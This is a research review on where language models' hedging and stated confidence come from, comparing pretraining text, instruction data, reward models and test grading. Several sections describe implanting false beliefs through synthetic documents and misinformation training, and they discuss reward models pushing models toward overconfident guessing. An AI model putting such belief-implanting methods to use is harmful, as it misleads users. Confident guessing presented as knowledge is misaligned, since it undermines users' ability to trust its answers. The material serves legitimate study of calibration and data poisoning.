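Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the models were trained on these corpora. Most developers train on news, forums and books of some kind, so this matters less than it may seem. A bigger problem is that some words are common in almost all English writing. "May" is more frequent than "conceivably" in news, novels and forum posts, so a model trained on any of them would probably rank the two words in the same order.

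An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Take ten markers, of which five are common everywhere and five are rare everywhere, and put each group in random order in both the corpus and the answers. There are 45 pairs. The 25 pairs that combine a common marker with a rare one always agree, and on average half of the other 20 agree as well. Tau is then

$$\tau = \frac{35 - 10}{45} \approx 0.56$$

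This correlation is higher than any of those between models and corpora, even though the only similarity in the example is the split between common and rare words. The comparison used only frequent markers, which should reduce the effect but not remove it. A useful baseline would be the correlation between two human corpora, such as Reddit comments and scientific papers. If that were also about 0.5, the models' correlations would show little more than that the models write English.

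Subject matter can also produce a correlation. Scientific papers and answers to science questions both discuss uncertain findings, so both might use words like "may" and "possible". A model could have learned to use those words from textbooks and still match the papers.

How often a model hedges also depends on the situation. In a separate test, Ulmer and colleagues gave models 250 trivia questions while assigning them different roles. The instructions let the models express confidence with a percentage, with a verbal marker or not at all. In a neutral setting, most models used only one of these forms or none. When playing a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed some uncertainty, often with both words and numbers. People also hedge more when addressing superiors, so the models may have learned this from human text. Even so, a count of hedges under one set of instructions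 is a poor guide to how often a model hedges in general.

Evidence from models with known training text is more direct. In *How About Kind of Generating Hedges using End-to-End Neural Models?* (2023), models trained on real human dialogues produced several types of hedge without being instructed to vary them. To find out whether fewer hedges in the training text lead to fewer in the output, researchers have to change the text and train again, as they did in the experiments described in the next section.

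Models can also depart from human habits. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) compared how often people and three Claude models correct themselves for emphasis, as in "not X, but Y". The models did this 33.5 times per ten thousand words in speeches, compared with 14.9 for people, but only 1.3 times in informal question-and-answer writing, compared with 8.2 for people. This kind of correction doesn't necessarily express doubt, but a model that simply reproduced the habits of each register would have come closer to the human rate in both.

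### Boosters and hedges in instruction data

A model may also get its stance from the examples used in instruction tuning. Ulmer and colleagues counted markers in 10,000 examples from each of four public datasets: Aya, Tülu 3, OpenHermes 2.5 and UltraChat. Boosters outnumbered hedges in all of them except Tülu 3. But most markers were neutral or ambiguous in every dataset except Aya.

By this count, the half of DCLM's good examples that came from OpenHermes probably contains more boosters than hedges, but that alone does not determine which pages the classifier selects.

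The count depends heavily on how the researchers sorted the markers. "Can" is on the neutral list, which may help explain why that group is so large, since instructions often contain sentences like "You can use a loop here". The booster list includes "must", "should", "will" and "have to", so the "should" in "You should save the file first" counts as a booster, even though the sentence gives advice rather than stating a fact.

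Researchers also disagree about what counts as a booster. Ulmer and colleagues count "I believe" and "should" as boosters, while Zhou and colleagues count "I believe" and "it should be" as hedges. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), which compares people's advice with models', describes a similar problem with its own booster list. The list includes "so", "right" and "well", which have many other uses, and the paper's results for boosters were less consistent. The excess of boosters in instruction data could shrink or disappear under a different list, so it is weak evidence that the datasets teach models to sound certain.

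### Tracing stated confidence to training examples

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the training examples that influence the confidence a model states. They mainly used OLMo models, whose training data is public. Each model answered a question, then gave a probability from 0 to 1 that its answer was correct.

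The researchers searched the training data for ten examples that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply. For each example, they calculated how training on it would change the model. They compared the direction of that change with the direction of the change from training on the whole exchange, including the stated confidence. The more similar the directions, the more influence they attributed to the example.

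The researchers then compared every example about the subject with every example about confidence and counted how often each kind had more influence. The examples about the subject had more influence in about 44% of comparisons for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, 59% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and 54% for an older OLMo of similar size. The largest model's stated confidence may therefore depend more on general text about confidence than on text about the question.

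A model that learned in this way could imitate how people state confidence without learning when confidence is justified. But the method estimates influence without retraining the model and covers only 20 examples per search, chosen by shared words. The method also concerns numbers, which models may learn to use differently from hedges. Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to style, but a single 13-billion-parameter model is weak evidence for that.

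### Copying a phrase or meaning it

Matching frequencies cannot show whether a model uses a hedge to express its own uncertainty. Suppose that writers use "probably" in 10% of their sentences and two models do the same. One uses it in the answers it is least sure of, while the other uses it at random. Both match the frequency in the training text, but only the first model's hedges help a reader judge how sure the model is of an answer.

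Copying human hedging faithfully would not guarantee that a model hedges usefully, because the hedges in training text express the writers' doubts. A historian may write "probably" about a date to which the model assigns high probability, or state without a hedge a date that rarely appears in the model's training text. Human hedges help a model express its own uncertainty only where it tends to be uncertain about the same things as people.

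In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested whether each marker has a stable meaning for a given model. For seven models and seven sets of questions, they measured how often answers containing a phrase such as "fairly certain" were right, then used those rates to predict the accuracy of other answers. The predictions were off by an average of 8.2 percentage points on new questions from the same set and 17.7 points on questions from the other sets. A model's answers containing the same phrase could therefore be much less accurate in one subject than in another.

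A model's hedges could reflect its internal confidence well but still be poor guides to accuracy, if that confidence is wrong. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether hedges match internal confidence in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had each model answer the same question repeatedly and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the original. If three out of ten did, they scored the model's confidence in the original as 0.7. For each uncertainty marker, they averaged these scores over all the sentences in which the model used it.

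The averages for different markers were close together and varied by subject. The ranking of the markers looked more stable, but mainly because the researchers had included unhedged sentences as if they were another marker. The table shows how closely the rankings from different sets of questions agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Model | With unhedged sentences | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
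| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |

All of these models except the smallest Qwen model distinguished hedged sentences from unhedged ones more consistently than they distinguished one marker from another. Whether a model hedges may therefore be informative even when its choice between "perhaps" and "probably" is not. If so, counting hedged sentences would capture most of the usable information, and replacing one hedge with another during cleaning would do less harm than removing it.

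Another test compares how certain an answer sounds to a human reader with how consistently the model repeats it. According to *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), a score of 1 means the two match perfectly and 0.5 means they are unrelated. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so readers can learn only a little about a model's confidence from its wording.

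Instructions can improve the match. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models' hedges were poorly calibrated by default but improved with explicit prompts. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports consistent gains from telling models that they are good at judging their own uncertainty. But when Liu and Cohan gave four models such an instruction, the average confidence behind different markers became even more similar. The instruction may help models sound appropriately confident overall without making individual markers more precise.

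Terranova and colleagues found that models sometimes expressed less than 25% confidence in an answer to a four-option question. This makes no sense as an estimate, because random guessing would be right 25% of the time and a model should be at least that confident in the option it rates most likely. The models also favoured percentages that were multiples of five. People round the same way, and Zhou and colleagues found peaks at such numbers in The Pile, so this pattern may well come from human text.

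Hedges can still indicate how likely a model is to be right. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), two models were less accurate when their wording was less certain. A Qwen model was right 79.9% of the time when it used words like "certainly", 41.7% with "I believe" or "likely", and 28.3% with "not sure" or "possibly". For a Llama model, the figures were 70.9%, 51.2% and 30.0%. The system also produced a well-calibrated numerical confidence, which may have guided the wording.

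The Qwen model's main weakness was that it used no marker in 67% of its answers, and only 58.7% of those were right. By these figures, about 726 of its wrong answers had no marker and 126 had a booster, but only 141 had a hedge.

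## Training experiments and the role of post-training

Researchers can test whether training text affects a model's confidence by changing the text and training again. No published experiment appears to have trained two models on the same documents, with the hedges removed for only one, and compared their confidence. The closest experiments change the mix of registers, label documents as false, or reword a single claim. Other researchers have kept the pretraining text the same and studied the effects of post-training, which is a rival explanation for confident answers.

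### Models trained on one register

In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained twelve small models, each on a different kind of web page. An automatic classifier had sorted the pages into registers such as discussion forums, opinion, and spoken text, which includes interviews and speeches. The researchers chose a lightly processed collection because heavier cleaning might have removed more of some registers than of others. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and was trained on up to 100 billion tokens. The collection held only 32 billion tokens of spoken text, so the model trained on that register went through the text about three times.

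All the models were then tested on the same knowledge and common-sense tests that Penedo and colleagues had used for FineWeb. The three best models were those trained on descriptions of people and things, on how-to guides, and on pages that combined instructions with information. The model trained on opinion text, such as reviews and opinion blogs, came fourth. The models trained on discussion forums, spoken text and news did noticeably worse.

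Myntti and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of registers. Adding opinion text to the three best kinds of page raised average accuracy considerably, above that of a model trained on FineWeb. Adding narrative text as well lowered it slightly, and including discussion forums and spoken text lowered it significantly.

The mixtures all had the same total size, so adding one kind of page left less room for the others. The four kinds in the best mixture made up all of its text, but only four-sevenths of the text in the mixture with the most kinds. Myntti and colleagues leave open whether conversation harmed the models or just displaced text that would have taught them more of what the tests cover.

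The opinion result is evidence against a simple link between personal stance and low scores. Reviews and opinion blogs improved the mixture, although they probably often contain "I think" and boosters such as "definitely". The model trained on news articles, which are mostly impersonal, was among the worst.

### What the tests leave out

These tests mostly check which of several options a model considers most likely, so they do not measure confidence. A model that gives the right answer only slightly more probability than the others scores the same as one that gives it nearly all the probability.

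Choosing training data by test scores can lead developers to drop conversation even if they have no objection to it. Suppose a developer trains one small model on a collection that includes forum threads and another on the same collection without them. If leaving the threads out raises the average test score by half a point, the developer drops them. The threads may also have taught the model when to write "I'm not sure", but the tests don't measure that, so the developer doesn't see the loss. The mixture that Wettig and colleagues chose for its predicted test scores, described earlier, contained almost no audio transcripts.

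Myntti and colleagues make a similar point about song lyrics. A model trained on lyrics is likely to score poorly when no test involves poetry, even though some people may want a model that can write it.

### Documents with a warning at the top

A more direct experiment is to state in the training text that a document is unreliable. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not*, a study of how to implant false claims in a model. They count a model as believing a claim if it uses the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements.

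For each false claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens that treated the claim as true. In one set, professional bakers baked cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. In a variation, they put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the notice also identified the false parts.

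The notices weakened the models' belief in blatant falsehoods, such as a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible claims. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the notice and identified the documents as false. They could discount the documents but apparently did not do so during training.

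The researchers varied the apparent authority of the source by replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, invented ones or none at all, but this also made little difference to belief. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

The only change that fully prevented belief in a false claim was rewriting the training material as conversations, each beginning with an instruction to pretend that the claim was true. When the researchers later questioned the model without that instruction, its answers showed no belief in the claim. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents.

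If an explicit warning does little to stop a model from learning a claim as true, an ordinary "probably" may also have little effect. Deleting the hedge would then do little harm, because the model would have learned the claim as true anyway.

This inference calls for caution. Most claims needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents for the model to learn them, so each one appeared in training far more often than most facts on the web would. The warning was also separate from the claim, whereas a hedge is part of the sentence that makes the claim. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false claim and discarded ambiguous answers. A hedged answer might well be ambiguous, so the scores are a poor measure of how firmly the model worded its answers.

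### Rewording a claim

Changing the words of the claim itself had a much clearer effect in an experiment about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police had reported that 183 people faced legal action, including 24 charged over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts turned this into more than 180 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, wrote training passages that combined either number with either wording, and trained a Qwen3.5 model on each combination three times. The table shows how often the trained models said that police had arrested people for arson.

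| Wording in the training passages | Number in the passages | Responses asserting arson arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests for arson | 24 | 7 of 12 |
| Arrests for arson | 183 | 8 of 12 |
| Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 24 | 0 of 12 |
| Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 183 | 0 of 12 |

Models trained on the cautious wording described the 24 people as charged over alleged deliberately lit fires in 6 to 8 of every 12 responses, while models trained on the arrest wording never did. An editor who changed "charged over alleged" to "arrested for" in a training collection could therefore change a model's description of the event.

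Cleaning rarely changes a claim this much. The two wordings differ in the hedge "alleged" and also in the legal facts, since being charged is different from being arrested. An experiment that removed only "alleged" might have found a smaller effect. The evidence also comes from one model and one news story, and the training was unusually concentrated. In a related experiment using the Facebook posts themselves, 100 passages made up 1.76% of the training text, far more than a single event would normally make up in a web collection.

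Models ignored a warning in one case and copied cautious wording in the other, possibly because they learn by predicting each word. A notice at the top does not change the words of the claims below it, so the model is still trained to write them without qualification. A hedge inside a sentence is one of the words the model is trained to predict. If this explanation is right, removing hedges from training text would affect a model's wording more than which claims it treats as true.

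### An unchanged answer with different probabilities behind it

Training text can also change a model's computed probabilities without changing its answer. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". With 500 such statements for each country, the smallest Qwen model still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But the gap between the two candidates had almost closed in those cases. They measured the gap as the difference *g* between the average log probabilities of the tokens in each name, which gives the false capital a preference of

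$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{g}}$$

Training on the false statements reduced the average gap between the true and false capitals from 18.4 to 0.15. When only these two answers are compared, the probability of the false capital rose from about one in 100 million to 46%, so the model still favoured the true one. These figures are not the probability that the model would print the wrong city, because they leave out all other possible answers.

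A reader who saw only the answer "Paris" could not tell that anything had changed. The change still affected a guessing game in which a fixed rule picked a capital using the model's answers to yes-or-no questions. In 63 rounds, the choice changed from the correct capital to the false one, and 26 of those rounds involved capitals that the model still got right.

Contradictory statements in training text can make a model almost as likely to give one answer as another, while its answers sound as firm as before. No one has yet tested whether cleaning has the opposite effect by removing rejected dates and other abandoned claims.

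### Why reward models penalise hedges

Post-training could make models sound confident whatever their pretraining text contains. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people choose between pairs of responses. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each response a score. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

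$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. Further training then adjusts the language model to produce responses that score highly. If the reward model dislikes hedges, the language model learns to avoid them.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that a public reward model of that period penalized hedging. They compared replies to questions about capital cities, varying how the replies opened. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, replies with boosters 0.82 and replies with hedges −1.86. By the usual formula for converting reward scores into preferences, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies predicts that people would prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time.

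The people whose choices trained the reward model showed a much weaker preference against hedging. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the responses they chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged responses 9% less often than plain ones. The reward model may therefore have turned their slight preference into a strong one. The comparison is rough, because the test replies were very short and differed mainly in their opening phrase, while the responses people judged differed in many ways.

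The annotators did not prefer boosters to plain statements, so such feedback mainly encourages answers with no marker of certainty or doubt. Readers take these plain answers as confident too. When Zhou and colleagues showed people only the beginning of an answer, about 90% said they would rely on it if it was plain, and a similar share said so if it contained a booster.

The researchers also compared the same models at different stages of training. Among three GPT-3 models, the base version and the version trained on example answers used more hedges than boosters, while the version trained with RLHF used more boosters than hedges. LLaMA-2 showed the same reversal between its base models and the versions given both kinds of post-training. These comparisons are stronger evidence for the rival explanation than comparisons between companies, because the LLaMA-2 versions share their pretraining.

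Even so, Zhou and colleagues also recommend adding podcasts, news transcripts and conversations to the pretraining text so that models learn a wider range of epistemic markers. Post-training could undo this if the reward model still penalises hedges.

### Confidence before and after reinforcement learning

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a similar bias in reward models when confidence was stated as a number. They gave one copy of a response a random confidence score from 0 to 3 and another copy a random score from 7 to 10. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when people had rejected the response.

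They then compared language models before and after reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, and report that this training generally worsened calibration. Their results for Llama 3 8B are more mixed, since its ECE, a measure of miscalibration, fell in nine of twelve comparisons.

The fall is mostly due to better answers. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. The last column below uses that assumption.

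| Questions given to Llama 3 8B | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | Implied average confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems, with written reasoning | 54.8%, 73.9% | 0.437, 0.257 | 98.5%, 99.6% |
| Common sense, answered directly | 71.8%, 76.4% | 0.208, 0.173 | 92.6%, 93.7% |
| Common misconceptions, answered directly | 41.1%, 46.5% | 0.461, 0.425 | 87.3%, 89.0% |

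On this estimate, stated confidence rose in all twelve comparisons, but never by more than 2.3 percentage points. The reward model's bias had the expected effect, but the effect was small because average stated confidence was already between 86% and 99% before any reinforcement learning. The model's answers were often wrong at that stage, so most of its overconfidence must have come from pretraining or from the example answers used in instruction tuning.

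Leng and colleagues also tried two remedies. In one, they retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the score it gives:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the score for the response without its stated confidence, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the model states 90% confidence, a response that scores one point above average gains 0.8 points, and one that scores a point below average loses 0.8. The model therefore does best when it states high confidence only for responses that score above average.

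With this adjustment, the ECE on common-sense questions was 0.046, compared with 0.173 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy was about the same. Developers can thus change a model's stated confidence considerably without changing its pretraining text. The method worked much less well on maths problems that the model had to answer without written reasoning. The model got only about 10% of them right, but its stated confidence was still roughly 90%.

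### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the way developers grade models also encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a date correctly, it gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". A developer who trains or selects models for high scores will therefore end up with models that guess.

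A penalty for errors would change this. If a wrong answer costs *c* points, a guess with a probability *p* of being right earns on average

$$p - (1 - p)c$$

which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than $c/(1 + c)$. With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points, only when it is more than 75% sure.

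The argument applies better to declining to answer than to hedging. Such tests give "It was probably 1989" and "It was 1989" the same point if the year is right, so they neither encourage nor discourage "probably". A reward model that scores hedged answers lower may then lead the model to drop the word.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper, co-author Vempala explains that pretraining alone leads models to produce some false statements. Post-training then sustains the problem by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error. On this account, cleaning could affect how many facts a model gets wrong, while grading affects whether it expresses uncertainty.

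OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper, gives an example of a chatbot whose wording apparently did not match its probabilities. When OpenAI asked the widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, the chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong. Each answer sounded certain, although a model that gives three answers to one question has probably spread its probability over several possibilities.

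The same incentive discourages developers from keeping conversation in pretraining text. In both cases, they choose what scores best on accuracy tests, which don't measure whether the model can show when it is unsure.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Post-training can also teach a model to estimate its chance of being right. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to do this before answering multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The final test covered topics that were not in the training.

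Before training, the models' stated estimates barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards the correlation was 0.73. The researchers read the later estimates from the models' internal values instead of asking for a number, so the improvement does not show that the models learned to word their doubts better. The training also left the adapted models unable to answer questions.

The models had learned to track two different things. On questions close to the training material, their estimates followed their actual accuracy. On less familiar topics, the estimates followed how consistently the model favoured one answer. The researchers measured this consistency as

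$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is high when they are spread evenly. Consider a question with four options. If the model gives each a probability of 25%, its consistency is 0. If it gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88, although its accuracy is only 1%.

For one Qwen model, the estimates on unfamiliar medical topics correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model strongly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the test questions were more like the training questions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99.

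These results suggest that post-training of this kind may not help a model recognise a mistake on a new topic if it has learned the false claim so thoroughly that it always gives the same answer. The pretraining text would still matter, because it largely determines which wrong answers the model gives consistently. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reports a related limit for models that interpret images. Training these models on their own results taught them how accurate they were overall, but not which kinds of question they were especially likely to get wrong.

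The low starting point in this experiment may not be typical. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models from different families 100 trivia questions and had them state their confidence with each answer. Although the models had no special training, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time. This figure is uncertain because the models made only nine and eight mistakes. Rewording the request for confidence also moved the scores by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. Still, the result suggests that some models can already report useful confidence when asked, even if they seldom express doubt unprompted.

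### Separating pretraining from post-training

To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, researchers need a measure of guessing. One option is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{questions declined}}$$

Suppose models from two companies each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first gives 240 wrong answers and declines 160 questions, so its guessing rate is 60%. The second gives 20 wrong answers and declines 380, so its rate is 5%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, so a low rate alone doesn't make a model useful.

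A twelvefold gap in how often two models guess would point to post-training, where developers can change guessing directly by rewarding or penalising "I don't know". Filtering pretraining text changes hedging only indirectly. In the rough estimate given earlier, DCLM's filter raised the density of hedges by 25%, which seems too little to explain the gap.

Even so, the gap would not be proof. Many companies keep their training data and methods secret, so the two models' pretraining text could differ more than it seems. The models could also differ in size. The guessing rate measures only whether a model answers, not how it words an answer or what probabilities it computes.

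There is also some evidence that stated confidence depends on pretraining text. When Xia and colleagues traced the confidence of the largest OLMo model back to its training data, they found that in more than half of cases the most influential example was a pretraining document about confidence. They caution that relying on the single most influential example can mislead. They also found that post-training changed the balance between text about the subject and text about confidence, but in opposite directions for different models, so its effect may depend on what the model learned earlier.

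An experiment with four models could separate the influence of hedges in the pretraining text from that of post-training. Researchers would pretrain one model on documents with their hedges intact and another on the same documents with the hedges removed. They would then post-train two copies of each model, rewarding guessing in one and penalising it in the other. If post-training has the stronger influence, guessing rates will depend mostly on which kind of post-training the models received. The pretraining need not take very much computation, since Myntti and colleagues used about 11,000 hours of processor time for each of their models. The researchers would need to record the models' hedges and computed probabilities as well as their guesses, because any of the three could change without the others.
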